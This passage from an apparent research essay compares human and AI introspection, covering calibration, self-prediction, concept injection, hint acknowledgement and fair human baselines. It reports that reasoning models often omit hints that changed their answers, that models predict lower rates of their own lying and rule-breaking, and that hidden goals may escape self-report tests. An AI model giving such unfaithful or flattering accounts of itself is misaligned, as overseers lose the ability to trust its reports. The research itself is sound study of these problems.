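The researchers went on to collect data for two years, following ChatGPT, Gemini (Bard's successor) and two Claude models through several updates. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, they found overconfidence in different models throughout that period. Steyvers and Peters summarise the study's 2025 published version as finding that people and models were both overconfident on the same tasks and that their confidence was about equally informative.

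Steyvers and Peters also identify a weakness in that second finding: Cash and colleagues measured it with the area under the curve and didn't adjust for how often each group was right. Suppose that a language model and a person both score 0.66, but the language model gets 84% of the answers right and the person 69%. In the simplest model of confidence, 0.66 is the highest score the person could have reached, while the language model could have reached 0.80. Equal scores are therefore evidence of equal self-knowledge only if the two groups did about equally well on the questions.

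Difficulty also affects confidence differently in people and models. People's confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does, so they tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B varied even less with difficulty. Their confidence also changed when the researchers told them to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, but their accuracy stayed the same. So at least part of their stated confidence came from a stereotype of the person they were imitating rather than an assessment of the answer.

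Training affects people and models differently too. Steyvers and Peters conclude from the evidence that training mostly improves people's calibration, without making them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Extra training has improved both in models, although the gains in telling right answers from wrong ones only partly carry over to other subjects. As with attribute weights, comparing a specially trained model with untrained people mixes up what the model can do with how much practice it has had. The 2024 and 2025 comparisons with people mostly used ordinary chatbots, and developers have since replaced nearly all of those chatbots with newer versions.

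## What can be said of AI introspection tests that no person has taken?

Many of the best-known tests of AI introspection have no human scores. People could take some of them with small changes. Others require researchers to read or alter the activity inside a network in ways that nobody can yet do with a brain. The table sorts the main tests and lists what researchers compare a model's score with instead.

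| Test | Could people take it? | Comparison in place of a human score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting one's own answer | Yes | The most common answer, or another model's prediction |
| Passing hard questions to a teammate | Yes | How hard the questions look to anyone |
| Mentioning a hint that changed the answer | Yes | Usually none |
| Predicting labels based on one's own internal activity | Partly, with a brain scanner | A classifier that sees only the text |
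| Noticing a planted concept | No | Trials with nothing planted |
| Finding which sentence researchers altered internally | No | Chance, or a classifier that reads the internal activity |

### Predicting one's own answer

In the study where Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o could, Binder and colleagues asked about hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of the model's reply would be if it were asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They then gave the model that prompt in a separate conversation. If it replied "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". The models had to predict without writing anything out first.

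Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, about as often as it would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. For example, a model that completes 80% of number sequences with an even number can score 80% by always predicting "even". After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time on new sets of questions. When the researchers changed a trained model's behaviour by teaching it another model's answers, its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour. But the models struggled to predict their behaviour on long tasks such as writing a story, and the training did not help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

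People would find the short questions too easy. A person could silently think of an answer, such as Togo, and read off its second letter. A perfect human score might therefore show only that people can hold an answer in mind without saying it. Binder and colleagues suggest that models may do something similar internally.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* made a stricter comparison, because some of its 21 open models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers asked each model which of two sentences was better English and calculated which one the model was more likely to produce. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The answers seem to have come from general knowledge of English rather than from access to the model's own probabilities.

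This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict their own behavior and asked about other things. A small amount of self-knowledge is also harder to detect when the outsider is very similar to the model being tested. People could take only half of this test, because linguists can ask them whether a sentence sounds right, and often do, but can't read off the probabilities in their heads.

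Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-prediction without special training. Models predicted a word up to ten words into their own reply, or which side of a moral dilemma they would take after reasoning about it. They also worked out which of five versions of a question had produced a reply, and wrote clues for a fresh copy of the model to guess a secret word. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

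That is weaker evidence of privileged access than it looks because these outsiders, unlike the one in Binder and colleagues' study, were not trained on the other models' answers. The models also all scored above 90% on the clue game, so it barely distinguished between them.

Of these tests, the dilemmas would suit people best. A person could predict how they would decide after an hour's thought, then think for an hour and decide. When models took the test, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its snap answers were.

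### Acting on what one knows

Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models' metacognition without asking them to describe themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate does on 50 questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

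Some questions look hard to everyone, so Ackerman adjusted for their apparent difficulty. The strongest remaining correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5, and models often relied heavily on how hard a question looked.

In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not shown that answer, and has to give a different one, which requires working out what it would have said. Of the models Ackerman analysed, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies could not explain.

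People could play both games, though in the second they would need enough time to forget their first answer. Ackerman lists human baselines for this kind of self-modelling as future work. Until someone collects them, Ackerman's remark that models lack an "expected human pattern" is based on an expectation about people, not on their scores in these games.

### Does the explanation mention the hint?

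Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether this working mentions what influenced the answer. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Working that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

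Nobody seems to have published a version of this test for people. Maier's two-cord experiment had a similar result, in that slightly less than a third of the people who were helped when he moved a cord said that it had helped them. But Maier questioned people persistently, whereas the models had to volunteer the information. The models' hints were also in plain text, while some of Maier's participants may never have noticed the cord moving. The similar percentages are therefore not evidence that people and models are equally aware of such influences.

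Researchers can give a model the same question with and without the hint, which lets them identify individual answers that the hint probably changed. This is a big advantage over the detergent experiment, where that was impossible.

The scores depend heavily on what counts as mentioning the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored 10,276 cases in which open models had switched to the hinted answer, using three methods. The first searched the models' written reasoning for set phrases. The second also had a panel of three language models judge the cases the search had missed. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had been a reason for the answer.

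| Share of cases acknowledging the hint | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third, while OLMo rises from ninth to third. A companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), calls the rankings stable, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. DeepSeek-R1's scores are far above the 39% that Anthropic reported for it, but the studies used different questions, hints and versions of the model.

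How often models mention a hint also depends on where researchers look and what form the hint takes. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models mentioned the hint in their working in about 88% of cases, but in the answer shown to the user in only about 33%. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a hint without mentioning it when it was a bare answer, but were more likely to mention it when it was an equation.

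A model can also leave out a hint without giving a false report. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Conversely, a model that repeated its whole prompt would score well on a phrase search even if it could not identify what had influenced it.

### Planting a thought

Concept injection has no close human counterpart. Lindsey recorded Claude models' internal activity as they responded to "Tell me about dust", subtracted their average activity for other words, and used the difference as the pattern for dust. Lindsey then told a model that a researcher might plant a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. Magnetic stimulation can disturb part of a person's brain, but it can't plant a chosen concept.

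To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a planted thought, name the concept, notice it before mentioning the word, and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing planted, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, far below 20%. In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

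Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the internal pattern for "bread" before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal activity as well as the text.

### What does the model notice?

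A model might notice that something is odd without noticing that the oddity is in its own activity. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they gave the model a strange prompt, such as a statement that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activity alone. Models that could detect planted concepts often reported the strange prompts as planted thoughts too. When they could choose between a textual change, an internal change and no change, they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. This is good evidence that these open models lack a special sense of their own activity, but Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

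Detecting a planted concept is also different from identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in up to 53.9% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Three-quarters of the wrong concepts it named were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people correctly sense that something has happened but invent a story about what it was.

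A planted pattern may also just make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked for this with unrelated questions and found no such effect in Opus 4.1. But Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked small models control questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, and concluded that a general shift towards "yes" undermines the usual test in these models. Lederman and Mahowald found a narrower problem in Qwen. At one of the layers where it seemed best at detecting planted thoughts, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported planted thoughts more often than that.

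A model that processes images might also mistake a planted concept for part of the picture. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) therefore gives full credit only if the model detects the concept, names it as a thought and doesn't claim to see it.

### Inside the model

Researchers have begun to trace how a planted pattern leads to a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model Gemma 3 27B has internal features that make "no" its default answer. A planted concept activates earlier features, which suppress the "no" features and allow the model to say yes. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

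The model's willingness to answer yes has a large effect on its score. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, so they removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The formula for d′ from research on confidence can show how much of this might be greater willingness:

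d′ = z(63.8%) − z(7.3%) = 0.35 − (−1.45) = 1.8

Under the simplest signal-detection assumptions, a version of Gemma with the same d′ that detected only 10.8% of planted concepts would give about one false alarm in 850 trials, a rate easily mistaken for zero. So the original model may have been just as sensitive but had a stricter threshold for answering yes.

Asking where the change is instead of whether there is one avoids this problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a concept at one of ten places in a text. Three small models found the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The models could still answer "none", and the researchers found that some parts of each model affected whether it reported a change,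 while others helped select the place.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked models which of nine sentences the researchers had altered inside the model, without allowing "none" as an answer. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, before any of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Macar and colleagues had found that Gemma, at the same stage, reported a change about 40% of the time whether or not they had made one. The two results are compatible because a model can have usable information about where a change is without having a sensible threshold for reporting one.

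Rubin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's internal activity. Early in OLMo's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time while the model was at chance. In an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Finding the altered sentence may therefore only require picking up an obvious trace, so success doesn't imply that a model can report its reasons for a decision. The model's score also fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later, so a low score in one setting doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

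### Being right because of the experiment

Morris and Plunkett worry that a report in the Macbeth experiment could be correct without depending on what it describes. The same worry applies to planted thoughts. Suppose planting the pattern for bread makes a model think about bread, and also directly makes the word "bread" more likely in its reply. The model would then correctly say it was thinking about bread, but it would have said so even without the thought. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. Hints have the same problem, since a hint in a prompt could cause a model both to use it and to mention it, without the mention depending on the use.

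Morris and Plunkett think that asking whether the model detects a planted thought is much less vulnerable to this problem. The pattern for bread has no obvious connection to being planted, so it is hard to see why it would directly make a model report a planted thought. They later acknowledged that even this question might have the same problem.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that bypassing can happen in practice. They trained small models to report a precise internal quantity, such as how active one of the model's own neurons was. The reports closely matched the neuron's natural activity. But when the researchers replaced that activity with a different value, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the activity from other information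 that usually went with it.

The man who estimated his heartbeat count from his usual pulse did much the same thing, and a similar check would detect this. If researchers sped up his heart without his knowledge and his answer stayed at 70, they would know he wasn't feeling the beats.

When Tang and colleagues included replaced values in the training, the models' reports matched the real activity much better and held up better on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text. The skill didn't extend to neurons or layers outside the training, so it was far from a general ability to introspect.

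Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause of choices and reports in the models that chose on behalf of invented characters. For each model, they measured which of the trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In 32 models that reported their weights accurately, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 would mean identical. In 32 matched models that chose well but reported badly, the average was 0.08. This is some evidence that the accurate reports drew on the same internal information as the choices, which a correlation between reports and choices can't show.

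### Who is the outsider?

Some studies of machine introspection include outside observers like those that made Nisbett and Wilson's results so informative. Binder and colleagues, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, and Naphade and colleagues all compared a model with other models. A web forum post in August 2026 complained that machine studies had dropped these observers, but it was based on 22 posts about language models on that forum.

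A classifier that sees only the text can also serve as the outsider. Singh and colleagues used one to re-examine an experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. The labels reflected whether a model was favouring a fact it had learned, such as that the capital of France is Paris, or a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of labels correctly 48% of the time. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was correct 57% of the time, so Gemma's score is not evidence that it used its own activity.

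The complaint applies more strongly to tests that use hints. Another model could read the question, the hint and the final answer, and guess whether the hint had affected the answer. Neither Anthropic nor Young reports comparing a model's acknowledgements with such guesses, so a high rate of acknowledgement would not show that the model knew more about its reasons than a reader could work out.

In concept injection tests, an outsider who sees only the prompt would have to guess whether the researchers had injected a concept, because the prompt is the same either way. A model that detects the concept more often than chance therefore has information that its users lack. Its developers can read the internal activity directly, though, and the classifier that Rubin and colleagues trained found the altered sentence more reliably than the model did.

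## Should an AI be judged against the spread of people, the best people or perfection?

Qwen3-32B's weight accuracy of 0.83 was close to the average for people choosing homes. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. It may be high enough to show that a model can describe its own choices with some accuracy, but far too low for a hospital that wants to know why a model recommended a drug.

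### Ranks and requirements

An IQ score is a kind of rank. Test designers set the average of a large sample at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so someone who scores 115 did better than about 84% of that sample. If everyone improved at the puzzles by the same amount, the designers would rescale the test and the average would still be 100. A driving test, by contrast, has a fixed requirement. The examiner passes anyone who drives safely, however well the other learners drove, so they could all pass or all fail.

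Comparing a model with the human distribution gives it a rank, like an IQ score. The rank depends on who is in the sample, as it does for alexithymia scores. A rank also can't show whether anyone in the sample is accurate enough for a particular job.

If perfection were the pass mark, every person would fail. It is more useful as the top of a scale, which is how Cash and Oppenheimer used their simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge. The best people are a less reliable benchmark, because luck helps put someone at the top of a small sample. Their scores can show that a task is possible, but not how accurate a model needs to be.

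### The case for comparing models with ordinary people

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) raises the concern that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer can give reasons for rejecting an application, but she may have made them up afterwards to justify a hunch. According to this argument, if people accept such explanations from each other, they have no good grounds for demanding better ones from a machine.

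The same argument applies to introspection. People often fail to notice that someone has switched the photograph they chose, but we don't conclude from this that people have no access to their own minds. It would be inconsistent to draw that conclusion about a model because it made a similar mistake.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring animals or machines against an inflated view of human ability. According to the paper, critics scrutinise the machine's performance much more closely than the human performance they compare it with. Measuring people's accuracy protects against this bias and against the opposite mistake of underestimating people, which can also happen in research on introspection. The decision scientists expected such a low human average that a model with a weight accuracy of 0.60 would have beaten it.

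Human scores also show a problem with using the average as a minimum. The average weight accuracy in the first homes study was 0.80. If introspection required that score, someone who scored 0.75 and had described her priorities fairly well would have no introspection, and neither would the participants who scored worse than chance. It makes more sense to say that such people introspect imperfectly, and to say the same about a model with the same score.

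This argument is weaker for scores near chance, which are not evidence that anyone introspected. We still assume that people with such scores can introspect because they, and others like them, have shown self-knowledge on other occasions, but a model may have no such record.

Someone can also score low on a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is capable of, from performance, what they do on a particular test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies. They stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported things to fall. But they have poor control of their hands, so they drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity.

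Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which make allowances for such obstacles. These allowances don't always reveal a hidden ability. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English. Nim learned some words but never mastered the grammar.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a comparison that was unfair to models. People had outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The final stage of the Macbeth experiment had the opposite imbalance, since only the models had practised self-report.

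Another of Millière and Rathkopf's examples doesn't carry over to introspection. A model may assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, but choose wrongly when someone asks which is better English. Millière and Rathkopf treat the question as an extra demand that hides what the model knows about grammar. In a test of introspection, however, researchers want to measure the gap between what happens inside a model and what it reports. An inability to report is therefore a real failure in such a test, although a confusing rating scale would still be an unfair obstacle.

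### Why a model might have to do better

Some uses need more accuracy than most people can offer. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations justify holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. Defenders of equal treatment can accept many such requirements, as long as they come from the task. If a task needs a weight accuracy of 0.95, for example, a person who scores 0.80 should fail too. The complaint of a double standard is fair only when someone rejects a model and then gives the job to a person who explains herself no better.

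A single model's errors can also repeat across millions of conversations. Suppose a bank employs 1,000 loan officers, and each has a 10% chance of not realising that applicants' postcodes influence her decisions. About 100 officers will give misleading reasons, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If the bank replaces them all with one model that has the same 10% chance of this blind spot, the expected number of misleading explanations is the same, but there is a 10% chance that every applicant gets one.

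People's mistakes aren't independent either. For example, everyone who saw both of Maier's hints credited the useless one. A mistake that one model makes everywhere may also be easier to find and fix, because testers can run the same case thousands of times and then retrain the model, whereas the bank would have to examine its officers one by one. But this only helps if testers can check the model's reports before the bank starts using the model.

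Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies to Zerilli and colleagues. Hill accepts that human decisions are opaque, but argues that their opacity is stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, because human minds evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly and are built from different data and for different goals, so a familiar-sounding explanation could hide a much stranger process. A familiar-sounding self-report could do the same. When an old friend says her tooth hurts, you can draw on your own experience of toothache and on years of knowing when she complains.

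Shared biology is good evidence that other people have toothaches, but weaker evidence that a particular person reports her motives accurately. People in the homes study had similar brains but very different scores. Knowing someone for a long time doesn't always help much either, since students' ratings of their own alexithymia barely agreed with ratings by people close to them. If some humans were as varied, fast-changing and potentially indifferent to human concerns as AI, Hill would not trust them with decisions either, so the argument is not that machines deserve less trust because they are machines. A developer could therefore earn some trust by observing one version of a model for a long time, but might have to start again with a new version.

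Models are also trained on many written accounts of human introspection. Lindsey points out that this gives them "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not they are. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares this to a fictional character's diary, which can sound introspective although the character has no mind to examine.

Šekrst (2026) acknowledges in *Who Put the I in AI?* that people also learn to talk about feelings from others. Šekrst thinks human reports count as evidence because researchers have shown that they depend on people's internal states, for example by changing in a regular way with the intensity of a stimulus. The influence of human text is therefore a good reason not to judge a model by how introspective it sounds, but it isn't an objection to testing whether its reports change when its internal state does.

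### Does scoring like a person mean introspecting like one?

A model that is as accurate as the median person does not necessarily introspect as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for crediting a machine with the ability that explains a human result just because the machine got the same result. The paper's main example is Centaur, a system built on a language model to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments. Accurate predictions show that Centaur can imitate people on these tasks, but not that it thinks as they do.

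Reaching the median human score doesn't show that a model introspects, because there are often other ways to reach it. In the heartbeat-counting task, for example, people can do well just by knowing their usual pulse. A model could likewise reach the median with a good theory of what people making choices want. The median person might have used the same shortcut, so even their score doesn't prove that they introspected.

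Equal scores can also hide differences in how reports are produced. For example, a woman and a model might both have a weight accuracy of 0.80 for choosing homes. Researchers then make quiet streets matter more to each of them, using a subtle visual cue for her and changing the model's internal activity. The woman reports that quiet streets now matter more, while the model repeats its old description. Her report depended on how she was choosing, unlike the model's, but nobody could have known this from the original scores.

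A model might also introspect in a way that no person does. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a model that adds numbers with an unfamiliar method. The model can add if its method works in general, whereas a model that has only memorised a list of sums cannot. They recommend using human abilities as a starting point for research on machines, without requiring machines to work the same way. Comsa and Shanahan (*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, 2025) also accept that AI introspection could differ substantially from the human kind. A score at the human median therefore shows that a model is as accurate as a typical person on that test, but not that it reached its answers in the same way.

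### Claiming that a model introspects

A scientific claim that a model introspects needs a fixed requirement, which should concern how the model arrives at its reports. Comsa and Shanahan propose a fairly undemanding one. A report must accurately describe an internal state, and that state must help cause the report.

Singh and colleagues think accurate reports aren't enough to show that a model monitors itself, and that researchers also need evidence about how the model works inside. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity in a network gets too strong. The rule would often be right, and its output would depend on the network's state, but it wouldn't be monitoring that state in any interesting sense. They compare genuine monitoring to a computer program that can get descriptions of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program just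 uses the values. Zou and colleagues believe they have some of this internal evidence, and argue that the components they found support a limited, functional kind of self-monitoring.

Zakharova sets a requirement that current models may be unable to meet, however accurate their reports are. Introspection, in Zakharova's view, needs a subject that lasts through the conversation and can't be mistaken about whose state it is reporting. Someone who reads an angry message and concludes "I'm angry" could be wrong about who wrote it. Zakharova thinks models' self-reports have this weakness because they rely on public text. That criticism applies more to reports about temperature, which a model can base on its earlier output, than to reports of planted concepts, where the text is the same whether or not the researchers have planted anything.

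Researchers can agree on a minimum without settling the definition. A model should have privileged access, and its reports should change when the state they describe changes. It could meet both conditions with modest accuracy. A model that scored 0.40 when outsiders scored 0.10 would provide better evidence of introspection than one that scored 0.80 when outsiders also scored 0.80. The human distribution is useful mainly for checking the test. If most people failed it, researchers should suspect that it required something other than introspection.

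### Relying on a model's explanations for safety

Engineers who use a model's explanations to catch dangerous behaviour should base their requirement on how much harm a missed case could do. Suppose people mention hints no more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so 25% of the time in Anthropic's experiment. The model would be typical, but anyone relying on its reasoning to find hidden influences would still miss three-quarters of them.

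An average score could also be misleading, because a model that correctly reported 99 harmless influences but omitted one dangerous one would score very highly. A better requirement would specify which omissions matter and how many of them the engineers can tolerate.

Blandfort and Pawar found in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) that models' mistakes about themselves tend to be flattering. They measured how often models from six labs did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, breaking rules or lying, and asked the models to predict how often they would do so in different conditions. The table shows how well various predictions matched the models' behaviour.

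| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's report about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

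The models apparently knew something about how AI systems behave but little about how they differed from one another, even though on some of the tests most of the measurable variation was specific to each model. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. For safety, this bias is worse than random error, because it makes the reports least reliable where a warning would be most useful.

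If a model correctly reports that it made a dangerous mistake, the warning is just as useful to a safety engineer whether the model introspected or inferred the mistake from its own records. But an outsider may be able to make the same inference. Blandfort and Pawar gave Claude Sonnet 4 records of other models' past behaviour, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with what those models did, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions from the same records. Engineers also have a practical reason to check that reports depend on the process they describe, since a report that doesn't depend on it will probably stay reassuring when the process becomes dangerous.

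Even a strict requirement may be impossible to test for hidden goals, where it matters most. Šekrst and Geld raise this problem for tools that translate a model's internal activity into English, and it applies to self-reports too. Researchers can check explanations of ordinary behaviour by other methods, but for hidden goals they know the right answer only if they planted the goal themselves. A model could therefore pass every available test and still fail to report a goal that nobody knew about.

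Human scores matter more when a model would replace a person. The model should then be compared with the people who do the job now, and the argument from Zerilli and colleagues is strongest in this case. If a model decides loans more fairly than the bank's officers and explains its decisions as well as they do, rejecting it because its explanations are imperfect would leave applicants worse off.

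### Using self-reports as evidence about welfare

If a model says that it is suffering, nobody can compare its accuracy with people's, because even human reports of pain cannot be checked independently. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) considered the self-reports of language models at the time worthless as evidence, since the models might just be repeating human text or saying what their trainers had rewarded. They proposed training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as how accurate they are on a topic or which part of a prompt most influenced an answer. If the models learned to answer by examining their internal states, the skill might extend to questions about pain and desire.

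To estimate how much introspection contributed, Perez and Long would train a second model on similar questions that don't require it. For example, instead of predicting its own accuracy on SAT maths questions, the second model would predict the average accuracy. If the first model reported having desires 30% of the time and the second did so 10% of the time, the ratio of 3 would be some evidence that introspection makes the model more likely to report desires. Perez and Long hope that training in introspection could make self-reports "informative but not infallible", as they are in people, but they are not confident that it would work.

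Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that this plan trains models on one kind of question and then asks them another. Some large models route each word through a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. A model can learn to report which of 256 experts a particular layer ranked highest, which Geiping compares to sensing the position of your arm. Researchers can check that report against a record of the rankings, but they have no such record of whether the model is in pain. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that a model trained on one introspective task may learn to extract only the information that task needs. A model could therefore report attribute weights more accurately than any person and still be unreliable about its own welfare.

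Existing AI self-reports also fail a basic check, because they change with irrelevant details. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that framing alone could shift the self-reports of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that a company's claim that its AI "reports being content" deserves scepticism unless someone has tested whether framing changes the report.

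Šekrst extends the criticism to models that deny being conscious. In the small open models Šekrst studied, denials of the "As an AI language model" kind were almost absent from the huge body of text used in early training, but common in a much smaller set of example conversations chosen by the developers. A denial that developers trained into a model is no better evidence than a trained-in claim to be conscious. Šekrst would accept a self-report as evidence only if it refers to the model itself, stays the same when the question is reframed, and either isn't something developers trained the model to say by default or depends on an internal state that researchers can identify without using the report. Šekrst argues that the standard isn't impossibly high, because ordinary human introspection meets it.

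A model's failure to report a state is also weak evidence that the state is absent. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added an internal pattern associated with pain to small open models while they worked on a task, and the models did not report it. The pattern may have nothing to do with suffering, but it could affect the models' behaviour without appearing in their self-reports.

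For welfare, conditions like Šekrst's are more useful than a rank among humans for deciding whether a report counts as evidence at all. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what someone proposes to do in response. Fairly weak evidence might be enough to justify letting a model end a conversation that it describes as distressing, since this has few downsides, but giving it legal rights would require much stronger evidence.

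Poor introspective accuracy is a reason to give less weight to a model's reports, but not to its welfare. A man with alexithymia may be unable to say whether he is frightened or in pain, so a good doctor would look for other signs.

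## How would a fair comparison between people and models be built?

Existing comparisons of weight accuracy gave people and models different numbers of attributes, different scoring and different amounts of practice. A fair comparison would use one test designed for both, and enough people to show where a model ranks among them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues pointed out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that machine learning had no agreed way of measuring how well people do on the tests given to machines, and several groups have since published advice on this.

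*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. Developers must also disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. Citing recommendations by Wei and colleagues (2025), it warns that small samples have often made human baselines noisy, and says researchers should ideally calculate in advance how many people they need. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, likewise says human baselines should be "statistically robust".

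Ranking a model among people requires many people to answer the same questions, so that each has a score on the whole test. In *GAIN* (2026), seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios. Their judgments show how people tend to respond to each scenario, but that average isn't enough to rank a model against individuals.

### Who takes the test?

A hypothetical study could compare how people and a language model choose between holiday cottages. The cottages differ on nine attributes, such as price, view and distance from the sea. Each participant chooses between 200 pairs of cottages and then reports how much each attribute influenced her choices. A week later, she repeats the task with new cottages so that the researchers can measure how stable her introspective accuracy score is.

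The researchers want to compare the model with American adults, so they recruit a sample that matches the country in age, race and gender, as Morris and colleagues did. In the first homes study, 237 of 300 recruits met the quality standards, and 22 of those did not return for a second session. At that rate, the cottage study would have to recruit about 330 people for 237 to complete both sessions. If each session takes an hour and pays $12, as in the homes study, participants' pay would total about $8,000.

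The rules for excluding people affect the model's rank. Morris and colleagues dropped participants who rushed through the instructions, failed comprehension questions or chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time, among other reasons. Careless people probably score badly, so dropping them would lower the model's percentile. The same rules should apply to the model, since it might also favour one side or leave attributes out of its report. Researchers should set these rules before seeing any scores, and publish the percentile with and without the excluded people.

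They also need to make sure participants don't use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its participants use AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. That makes sense for measuring how people work today, but allowing AI tools in the cottage study would mean partly comparing the model with other models. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) tracked mouse movements, recorded when people left the page and included a hidden checkbox to deter AI agents. In one of its experiments, 107 of 344 recruits failed the quality checks, a larger share than in the homes study, so 330 recruits might not be enough.

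### Giving both the same test

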